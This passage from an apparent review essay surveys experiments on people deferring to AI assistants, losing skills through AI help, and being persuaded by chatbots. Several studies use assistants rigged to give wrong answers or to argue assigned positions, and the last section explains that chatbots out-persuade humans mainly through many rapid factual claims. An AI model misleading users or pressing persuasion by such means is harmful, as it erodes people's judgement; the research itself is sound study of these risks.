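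People with the assistant were also more confident, averaging 77.0% against 65.3% in the unaided group. Some of this increase was justified, because their average accuracy was about 51%, 5 points higher than without the assistant, even though it was wrong half the time. But confidence rose by 11.7 points, and it did not fall reliably among people who happened to receive more wrong answers.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

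In Study 2, 485 people could use the assistant on every puzzle except one, which they attempted unaided for comparison. About half of them had 30 seconds per puzzle. People with the time limit consulted the assistant slightly less often, on 49.9% of puzzles compared with 53.9% for those without it, although Shaw and Nave had expected the limit to increase reliance on the assistant. The two groups followed wrong advice at nearly the same rate, 72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without.

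The time limit made people worse at the puzzles. Unaided accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the assistant at least twice, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 71.3% when the assistant was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. With a correct assistant, these users still did much better under the time limit than unaided people did without one. But participants chose how often to use the assistant, so some of that difference may come from the kind of people who used it regularly.

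Study 3 tested whether people would catch more errors if they had a reason to. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The others received neither reward nor feedback. Among people who consulted the assistant, those with rewards and feedback rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they had not become suspicious of all advice.

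Shaw and Nave conclude that rewards with feedback reduce cognitive surrender without eliminating it. Rewards and feedback raised accuracy on puzzles with wrong advice from 30.7% to 45.5%, but they raised unaided accuracy more, from 42.4% to 64.2%. Compared with similar people working alone, accuracy with wrong advice was 18.7 points lower in the rewarded group and 11.7 points lower in the unrewarded group. The difference between those gaps could be chance, because each person answered only one puzzle unaided, but there is no sign that the gap shrank. Rewarded participants may have rejected more wrong advice mainly because they worked harder on all the puzzles, not because they became better at judging the assistant. The effects of the money and the feedback also can't be separated, since the same people received both.

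People in Study 3 rated their confidence after each answer. Their average confidence was 82.2% with the assistant available and 77.5% without it, and it was about the same whether the assistant was right or wrong. Still, the answers people felt surer about were more often right.

### Who follows wrong advice

Shaw and Nave measured participants' trust in AI, need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking) and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). In Study 1, among participants who asked for advice, those one standard deviation higher in trust had about 3.5 times the odds of following it when it was wrong, while those one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence had about a quarter of the odds.

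People who enjoyed thinking (those high in need for cognition) were more accurate when the assistant was wrong, partly because they consulted it less. Once they had opened the chat, need for cognition did not reliably predict whether they followed its advice. In Study 2, only trust predicted following advice, while need for cognition and fluid intelligence did not. In the pooled data, all three traits predicted it, and trust had the largest effect.

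Other research supports the finding on trust. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites work by Klingbeil and colleagues in which trust predicted over-reliance and some users followed AI advice despite clear evidence against it, which left them and others worse off. But in Shaw and Nave's data, it is unclear whether trust led participants to accept answers or accepting answers raised their trust, because they filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles. Someone who had accepted six answers without noticing a mistake could reasonably report high trust.

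### How reliable an assistant has to be

One could object that participants were behaving sensibly. ChatGPT is usually right about short puzzles, and nobody had told them that this version was rigged. Shaw and Nave accept much of this objection. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave said that surrendering to an AI makes sense when it is right, and that people then get more done.

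The figures from Study 1 show how good an assistant must be before access to it raises average accuracy. Let q be the share of questions on which it is right. If people go on relying on it as they did in the study, access helps when

71.0q + 31.5(1 − q) > 45.8

An assistant raises average accuracy if it answers more than about 36% of questions correctly (14.3 ÷ 39.5), so it can be wrong on most questions and still help. If people copied every answer, the break-even point would be 45.8%, their accuracy without the assistant. The actual break-even point is lower because people ignored the assistant on many puzzles and rejected wrong advice more often than right advice.

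The same calculation for Study 3 gives different results depending on how hard people were trying.

| Group in Shaw and Nave | Accuracy without assistant | When it was right | When it was wrong | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Study 3, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Study 3, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

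The rewarded group scored higher on their own, so they needed a more accurate assistant to benefit from it. With an assistant that was wrong half the time, they averaged 63.3%, about the same as the 64.2% they averaged without one.

People would probably rely more on a better assistant, since those who rarely see a mistake tend to stop looking for them. But this would hardly affect the average. Even if people missed every error the better assistant made, so that the 31.5% fell to zero, the break-even point for Study 1 would rise only to about 65%, which current assistants easily exceed on puzzles like these.

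Shaw and Nave reply that the failure lies in not noticing errors. In the same call, Nave said the two most important results were that people with a wrong assistant did worse than people with none, and that they felt more confident. The puzzles suit this argument because anyone who pictures the sheep for a few seconds can see that seven is wrong. Yet most people in Study 1 accepted the wrong advice, following it only 13 percentage points less often than right advice.

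Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) quotes Nave as saying that a good system helps when it is right and does no harm when it is wrong. In Study 1, people solved 45.8% of the puzzles alone and 31.5% with wrong advice. If wrong advice had done no harm, their average accuracy would have been about 7 points higher with an assistant that is right half the time, and 0.7 points higher with one that is right 95% of the time.

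Both sides are therefore partly right. Following a reliable assistant is a good policy for getting answers, as the checking rule from the previous section implies, but a high average score doesn't show whether people still reason for themselves.

### Learning that an assistant is unreliable

People should defer less to a source that keeps making mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in four preregistered experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In the first, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn, instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could.

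In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. Students saw the correct answer after each conversation. For the fifth, the researchers chose the question each student felt least sure about, and the assistant always argued against the student's answer. It persuaded 95% of students in the always-right group, 80% in the half-right group and 61% in the always-wrong group. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Students learned from the errors, but even after four in a row, more of them switched than chance would explain.

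Jones and colleagues report that, with feedback, people adopted the answer of a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and that of a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and people did not reliably favor the assistant with the better record. The student with the voting-age essay also lacks feedback when she uses an assistant. If it misjudges her argument, a teacher may not tell her until two weeks later, if at all.

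These students had less chance of catching errors than Shaw and Nave's participants. They scored 49% on the initial questions, no better than guessing, so when they accepted a wrong answer, they were often giving up a guess rather than their own reasoning. It is more worrying that their confidence on the fifth question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% afterwards, when a detached inquirer would have remained unsure. Their accuracy on that question went from 51% to 47%.

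### Giving up "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave counted answers as right or wrong and did not study whether people would decline to answer. This was the main question for Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. The assistant used StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always got these questions wrong. Participants could always leave an answer blank or say that they didn't know.

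In the first experiment, people withheld an answer 36% of the time without the assistant and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In a repeat with prerecorded answers from the same model, the rates were 44% and 3%. Across the later experiments, participants with no money at stake got 27.5% of the questions right without the assistant and 9.2% with it, so some people must have given up right answers that they knew or could have guessed. In the experiment that measured confidence, participants rated theirs at 29.6 on a 100-point scale without the assistant and 75.9 with it.

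In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer. In the two where people could choose whether to ask the assistant, those with money at stake asked it less often. When the assistant was available, they were also right more often than people with no money at stake, but less often than people without the assistant. In the experiment that reminded people of the stakes before every question, they declined to answer 8% of the time with the assistant and 41% of the time without it. When no money was involved, people with the assistant declined 2% of the time.

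Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But whether delegating is sensible depends on what a person could have known, and the participants had no way of knowing that the advice was so unreliable. Several newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the same questions correctly, so someone used to such a model might reasonably expect good answers about films. The experiments do show that one confident reply is enough to end most people's doubt on a subject where they have little other information.

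In an interview with Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, Shaw said that researchers should let people decide whether to consult a live assistant, because showing them a ready-made answer is not the same thing. Marcoccia and colleagues tested both approaches. When the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, people withheld an answer 1% of the time, compared with 35% when there was no advice. Whether people choose to ask for advice seems to make little difference to how often they withhold an answer.

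### Physicians given faulty advice

All these participants were students or members of the public with little at stake. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier experiments on more practical subjects, in which people received incorrect AI answers about nutrition, medical searches and law-school admission questions. *The Decision to Verify* reports that Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that people with access to AI checked facts less and performed worse on medical questions. Laypeople may lack the knowledge to do better, so physicians are a stricter test.

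In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had already completed 20 hours of AI training. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those with unaltered recommendations. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 23 percentage points.

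Expertise and training did not fully protect these physicians, which agrees with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about older automation. But both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether the physicians with faulty advice did worse than they would have alone. The trial was also small, and the physicians worked from written cases rather than treating patients.

### Whether the results need a third system

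Shaw and Nave present their experiments as evidence for what they call Tri-System Theory. The theory extends an account of thinking, popularised by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in which System 1 is fast and intuitive and System 2 is slow and deliberate. They add AI as System 3, which is external to the brain, automated, data-driven and responsive to its user.

The theory describes several routes to an answer, including cognitive offloading and cognitive surrender. A person who surrenders has at most a brief intuition before she adopts the assistant's reply. On another route, called "autopilot", she has no intuition of her own.

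Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the assistant's, as the theory predicts, but any theory on which people often follow advice, including automation bias, predicts the same result. Shaw and Nave say that surrender differs from automation bias because it is a broad disposition to stop deliberating altogether, not only a tendency to make particular errors. Their data don't establish this, because they identified surrender by the final answer. When participants had consulted a wrong assistant, Shaw and Nave classified following it as surrender (73.2% of cases) and overriding it with the right answer as offloading (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, participants rejected the advice but still got the puzzle wrong. Under this classification, a person who thought hard about the assistant's explanation and found it convincing would count as having surrendered.

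*Before You Think* (Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026), which defends a rival theory, raises two further objections. The first is that surrender is ordinary epistemic deference, like accepting a doctor's diagnosis without following the reasoning, and that a confident human adviser would probably have produced the same results. The second is that people can't surrender to part of their own mind, so if they surrender to the assistant, it is an outside source and not a third system of thought. Its own theory, "System 0", treats AI as a layer that filters and arranges information before a person begins to think, as when a search engine puts an AI summary above its results.

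One experiment by Jones and colleagues bears on the first objection. People adopted the answers of AI advisers 83% of the time and those of human advisers 65% of the time, and a good record increased trust in the AI advisers more. However, the human advisers were other participants and may have argued less well. In the Wharton summary, Shaw says that human experts, unlike AI, know one field, are not always available, and show signs of doubt. These are good reasons to expect more deference to AI, but as Ganapini and colleagues say, an increase in a familiar behaviour can be explained without proposing a new part of the mind.

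Automation bias and ordinary deference can explain the results so far without positing a third system. The distinction between offloading and surrender is still useful, even without the rest of the theory. To test whether people stop deliberating, researchers could give participants the same wrong answers in the same words, attributing them to an AI for some and to a human expert for others. They would also need to record how long each person spent on the puzzle and whether they tried to work it out.

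## Experiments that take the assistant away

Someone who solves more problems with an assistant may be learning from it or only passing on its answers. To find out which, researchers have one group practise with an assistant and another without, then test both groups without it.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes people who already have a skill from people who are still developing it. Controlled studies mostly recruit students and novices, and even an experienced programmer is a learner when using an unfamiliar tool. Most of these trials therefore test learning, not deskilling, which is the loss of skills people already have. The best-known evidence on deskilling, about how well endoscopists spot growths without AI, comes from hospital records.

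### Three short experiments

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in all. In the first, 354 people worked through twelve fraction problems, from sums like 3/5 + 1/4 to three-step calculations. Just over half of them had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in a sidebar. It already had each problem and its solution, so they could get the result just by typing "answer?". Everyone then attempted the same three problems without the assistant. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone has stopped trying.

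People who had used the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%. The control group, which never had it, solved 74% and skipped 11%. However, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. People with the assistant could meet the second requirement by copying its answers, even if they couldn't do fractions. These exclusions removed 43 of the 163 controls but only 6 of the 191 people with the assistant, so the remaining controls were probably more able to begin with than the remaining assistant users.

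If all 49 of those people had failed all three test problems, counting them would bring both groups to about 55%, closing the gap. That assumption is extreme, but the possibility means the first experiment can't establish the size of the effect, or even that there is one.

Experiment 2 avoided this problem. Its 667 participants began with three easy fraction problems and no help. Liu and colleagues excluded those who solved none of them or failed an attention check, about 12% of the assisted group and 13% of the controls. The controls had a sidebar showing worked solutions to the easy problems, which disappeared before the test so that both groups lost a resource. The assisted group then solved 71% of the test problems, and the controls solved 77%. The groups skipped 10% and 7%, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.239; if there were no real effect, a gap at least this large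 would appear about 24% of the time).

The gap of six percentage points is small, less than a fifth of a problem per person on a three-problem test, but there are good reasons to think it is real. One is that it was about the same, 78% against 85%, among people who had solved all three easy problems.

Experiment 3 tested reading comprehension. Participants read pairs of short texts that disagreed, for example about whether video-game tournaments are a sport, and chose how one author would reply to the other. They answered five such questions with or without the assistant and then three alone. Among the 168 people who passed the initial checks, those who had used the assistant got 76% right, compared with 89% for controls. Any answer given in under five seconds counted as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts that fast. Former users skipped 8% of the questions and controls 1%.

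### Lost ability, missed practice or annoyance

Practice would explain the controls' better unassisted performance more simply than damage from AI would. Liu and colleagues say that AI "impairs" unassisted performance, which suggests damage, but adults don't forget how to multiply fractions or read in a quarter of an hour. The controls had worked through the problems themselves and seen the correct solution after each mistake, while many people with the assistant had only asked it for answers. One of the three fraction problems on the test, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had appeared during practice, so some controls may have remembered working it out. The reading questions also follow a few patterns that people could learn to recognise.

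Annoyance or impatience may also have contributed, since people who had been getting instant answers suddenly had to do tedious work for no extra money. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change a person's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can manage. Skipping fits both ideas. A skipped problem counted as wrong, so in Experiment 2 the three-point difference in skipping could account for up to half of the six-point difference in solving.

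The instructions in that experiment may explain some of the rest. They encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, and the other group to use the AI. Any controls who still had their paper in front of them when the test began would have had an advantage unrelated to ChatGPT's effect on people.

A third group that spent the practice period on something unrelated could help to separate these explanations. If former users scored the same as this group, they had only missed some practice, but if they scored lower, using the assistant had done some harm of its own. Testing everyone again the next day would show whether the effect outlasts the irritation. Liu and colleagues did neither, so their warning that months or years of daily use could do profound damage is a conjecture.

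Even if missed practice explains the whole gap, it is still an example of crowding out.

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of Experiment 2, Liu and colleagues asked people in the assisted group how they had used the assistant, and 61% said they had mainly asked it for answers.

| Use of the assistant in Liu and colleagues' Experiment 2 | People | Solved on the test | Skipped on the test | Change in share solved since the opening problems |
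|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| Not used | 37 | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

The people who asked for answers account for the whole decline, and those who asked for hints did about as well as the controls. But people chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so these results don't establish that answers do harm and hints don't. Those who ignored the assistant (third row) beat the controls by 12 points without any help from it. They were probably better at fractions, or more determined, than the average participant. The control group would have included some people like them, along with many who would have copied answers if they could.

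Liu and colleagues point out that all four groups did about equally well on the three opening problems. But those problems each took only one step, so they were too easy to show much about who would cope with harder ones. Liu and colleagues also say that the comparison isn't necessarily causal.

A fairer comparison needs researchers to decide who gets hints and who gets answers. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a trial that did this in school mathematics. The trial took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms and four ninety-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with GPT Base, a plain chatbot running on GPT-4, and others with GPT Tutor, a version instructed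 to give hints without revealing the answer. A third group practised without AI.

KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that during practice, pupils with GPT Base solved 48% more problems than those without AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor solved 127% more. On a later test without any assistant, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the pupils who had never had AI, or about 25 marks for every 30 those pupils scored. The GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the pupils without AI.

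This is stronger evidence than the fraction experiments because these pupils studied real school topics over several sessions, and the comparison group studied as pupils normally do. It also shows that assisted scores can mislead. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have ranked GPT Tutor far ahead of everything else and unaided practice last. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, concludes that pupils tried to use GPT-4 as a "crutch".

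The hints prevented most of the harm, but pupils who used them learned no more than pupils who worked alone, despite solving more than twice as many practice problems. Pupils who used AI, including high achievers, also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's online magazine.

Ready-made answers can harm learning even without AI. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports two five-week randomised trials in high-school physics, with 387 pupils in total. In the first trial, of 121 pupils, low achievers improved considerably when an AI system gave them hints towards a solution. Medium achievers did worse when they had conventional workbook answers. High achievers' marks did not improve, and they became worse at regulating their own study. These differences are uncertain because there were so few pupils at each level, but the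 decline with workbook answers suggests that the harm comes from getting the answer too soon, whether or not AI provides it.

### A button that reveals the best move

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani (2025) followed learners for much longer in the working paper *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*. More than 200 students from chess clubs trained for twelve weeks on a purpose-built app, alongside their usual coaching. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, Poulidis's description of the platform, all the students received an automatic alert when a position contained an especially good move, and after playing they learned whether they had found it. These alerts were already a kind of AI tutoring. One randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted it.

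The group without the button improved by 64%, and the group with it improved by 30%. Students with the button played fewer training games and felt less of a sense of accomplishment. They used it sparingly at first, but by the end they asked for the best move every three to four moves, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The gap persisted in a test several weeks after training ended, so temporary annoyance at losing the button can't explain it.

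INSEAD Knowledge reports that students increased their use of the button even though they knew they were relying on it too much. One told the researchers that it wouldn't help him win against people later on. Strong players overused it too, while students who played for the love of chess resisted it somewhat better. Kant would have recognised this knowing overuse as a failure of resolve. The students' awareness also weakens the idea that warning people about over-reliance will be enough.

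The loss was greatest when students asked for help with positions that were difficult but within their reach. Poulidis and colleagues call this range the "zone of proximal development", a term from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Glessmer (2026) argues that another name might have been better, because Vygotsky was describing how children learn through social contact with adults and more capable peers.

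The study isolates the effect of having answers on demand, which was large over the twelve weeks. It doesn't compare AI with no AI, because both groups had AI help. It also doesn't show a loss of skill, because both groups got better at chess, though students with the button improved less than they could have.

Students who study with AI can do worse on later tests. Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as Cognitive Crutch*, randomly assigned undergraduates to study artificial intelligence and machine learning with ChatGPT or by traditional methods, then gave them a surprise test after 45 days. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, the ChatGPT group did worse. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's own use of AI, cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring system over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds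 of problem that AI could do for them, and they later remembered less in supervised tests. That analysis had no random assignment, so other changes over those years may have contributed.

### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers who regularly used the language Python but had never used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had an assistant running on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request, while the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research, says participants knew the quiz was coming.

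Programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz than those without it. That is about 15 percentage points, although Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers with AI were not reliably faster, partly because some spent up to eleven minutes writing requests. However, they all finished the second task, while four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time.

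Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found that the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so by fixing them people learned material that was later on the quiz. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it took longer but made no noticeable difference to quiz scores, so extra time alone doesn't seem to help.

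The recordings also showed six ways of using the assistant. Twelve people had it write most of their code or repeatedly asked it to find and fix their mistakes, and these groups averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz. Another twelve asked it only about concepts, or asked for explanations of the code it wrote, and these groups averaged between 65% and 86%. The contrast resembles the one between answers and hints in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, and has the same weakness, because the programmers chose their own methods. Each of the six groups had only two to seven members, so one very able programmer could change a group's average considerably.

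Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, complains that people treat the paper as proof that AI makes programmers slower and dumber. The paper doesn't prove either claim. The programmers learned less about one library in under an hour than they might have without AI, but they didn't lose any skill they already had. In a real job they would probably return to the library many times. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 reported at least seven years of coding experience, so inexperience doesn't explain the result. If experienced people also learn less when an assistant does the work, the first section's example of a programmer who reads every line but can't write a function two years later is more plausible. No trial has yet followed anyone long enough to test whether that happens.

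In Shen and Tamkin's early online trial runs, about a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin then switched recruitment platforms and checked the screen recordings. Liu and colleagues recruited online too, and asked participants not to use other AI tools. If some used them anyway during the final test, the true gap could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

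### Essays and brain recordings

The most widely discussed study in this group is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a preprint by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab. They asked 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool, and recorded the brain's electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). According to *PAUSE*, the ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the brain vary together. They also had trouble recalling what they had written and felt the least ownership of it. Kosmyna and colleagues coined the term "cognitive debt" for this reduced engagement.

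The recordings made while people had ChatGPT reveal little about lasting effects, because someone who hands over most of the writing has less to do and would be expected to show weaker signals. The word "debt" implies a later effect, which only the fourth session could test. In that session, former ChatGPT users wrote without it and people who had written unaided used it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that the former ChatGPT users remained less engaged without it, but that only 18 people took part in the session. The evidence for a lasting effect therefore comes from about half of them.

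*Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) criticises the original study's small sample and EEG analysis, says that the analyses are hard to reproduce, finds inconsistencies in the reported results, and recommends more cautious conclusions. These criticisms do little to weaken the finding about recall, which doesn't depend on EEG. The student who let an assistant write her essay on the voting age would probably struggle to defend it in class the next day. But the study is far too weak to show that ChatGPT changes the brain in any lasting way, and the school and chess trials are better evidence that people learn less.

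### When AI tutoring helps

Many other studies report that pupils do better with AI. *Phase-Specific Effects of AI in Self-Regulated Learning* is a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 35 studies from 2013 to 2025. The average benefit was about 0.51 standard deviations overall and 0.80 for generative AI. A benefit of 0.80 would put the average pupil with AI above roughly 79% of pupils without it.

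The abstract doesn't separate studies that took the tool away from studies that let pupils keep it. If all the figures came from pupils working without AI, they would be hard to reconcile with the Turkish trial. But the benefit was larger while pupils were carrying out a task than in other phases of learning, and if they still had AI then, much of the benefit may have been the AI's work. GPT Base also succeeded by that measure, raising practice scores by 48%.

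A World Bank trial in Nigeria comes closer to showing a real gain. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone and colleagues, 2025) reports on a six-week after-school programme in which secondary-school pupils used a GPT-4 chatbot to learn English, guided by teachers. The pupils did better than the comparison group on their regular end-of-year exams, which they took without the chatbot. But the comparison group had no after-school programme, so some or all of the gain could have come from the extra hours and the teachers.

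The physics trial, too, found gains from AI hints among low achievers. These pupils are the least likely to make progress alone, so a hint may let them practise where they would otherwise have given up. In that case, it replaces little of their own reasoning. The same hint replaces more for a pupil who could have solved the problem in another five minutes, and a full answer replaces even more.

### Writing, calculators and search engines

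People commonly reply to all these findings that the same was said about every earlier aid to thought. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which the god Theuth offers writing to the Egyptian king Thamus as a remedy for forgetting. Thamus answers that people who rely on written marks will stop exercising their memories and will seem wise without being so. Readers often point out that we know of this complaint only because Plato wrote it down.

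Thamus may have been right about memory, even though writing succeeded. Few people today can recite long poems by heart, as many people in oral cultures could. Writing was worth that loss because it made new kinds of reasoning possible, including long arguments that a reader can check line by line. Whether AI assistants will bring a comparable benefit is a separate question from whether they have drawbacks. Socrates also complains that a written text can't answer questions and only repeats itself. His objection doesn't apply to an assistant, which can answer, but that gives the reader less reason to work out the answer herself.

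Calculators are a better comparison because researchers tested pupils after taking the calculators away. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies of calculators in schools and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and that average pupils improved. In fourth grade, however, at about age nine or ten, sustained use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills. Aimee Ellington (2003) combined 54 studies and found mixed results when pupils took tests without calculators, but no case in which calculators had hindered their skills.

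The calculator studies are the best evidence against alarm, because critics made a testable prediction that largely failed. But the pupils in those studies were also learning arithmetic by hand, and they still had to decide what to calculate. GPT Base would make that decision and do the calculation. The studies therefore support using AI alongside unaided practice more than in place of it. The fourth-grade exception also suggests that it matters whether pupils learn the skill before they get the tool.

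The evidence on search engines is less settled. Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner (2011) described what became known as the "Google effect", people's tendency to remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up. In one of their experiments, people typed trivia into a computer and remembered less of it if they believed the computer would save it. In another, people responded more slowly to computer-related words after hard questions, which the researchers took as a sign that the questions had made them think of computers. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, including the one about computer-related words, which failed to replicate. Julia Schooler and Benjamin Storm (2021) did find worse memory for saved information, but only when people had reason to trust the saving process.

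Even if the Google effect is reliable, it concerns memory for facts, not the ability to reason. Shen and Tamkin's experiment also allows a direct comparison of search with AI, because the programmers in its control group could search the web throughout. They still learned more about Trio than those with the assistant. They could find pages about the library, but they had to read those pages, write the code and work out why it failed.

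## Experiments on persuasion and flattery

Most of the questions in the experiments so far had right answers, so researchers could count mistakes, but they can't do that for a claim like "sixteen-year-olds should vote." If the student discusses her essay with an assistant and changes her opinion, that isn't necessarily a problem, because a good argument should change her mind. It matters whether the assistant gave her reasons she could weigh or persuaded her in a way that would have worked equally well without good reasons.

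### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders. In four preregistered experiments, 6,923 paid participants held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The typical conversation took 14 minutes. Participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

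The human persuaders had strong incentives and, in most groups, time to prepare. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group was made up of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

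| Human persuaders in the 2026 experiments | Number | Rise in agreement compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

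The coached debaters had spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance. Among participants who began opposed to the proposal, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with human persuaders, depending on the group.

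The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The stakes were low, and the canvassers had to type, though they had probably gained much of their experience talking to people in person.

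Most of the change in opinion faded. In a follow-up they had not preregistered, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the proposals once more. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

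### Why the chatbots were persuasive

The chatbots' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut the number of factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. However, the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, so they might narrow the gap in ordinary online debate.

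An earlier and larger study had already suggested that the number of claims a model makes helps explain how persuasive it is. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Training a model with ten times as much computing power made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. Later training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

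The researchers also gave the models different persuasive strategies. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as they could. Two well-known psychological techniques did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (using sympathetic listening and personal stories).

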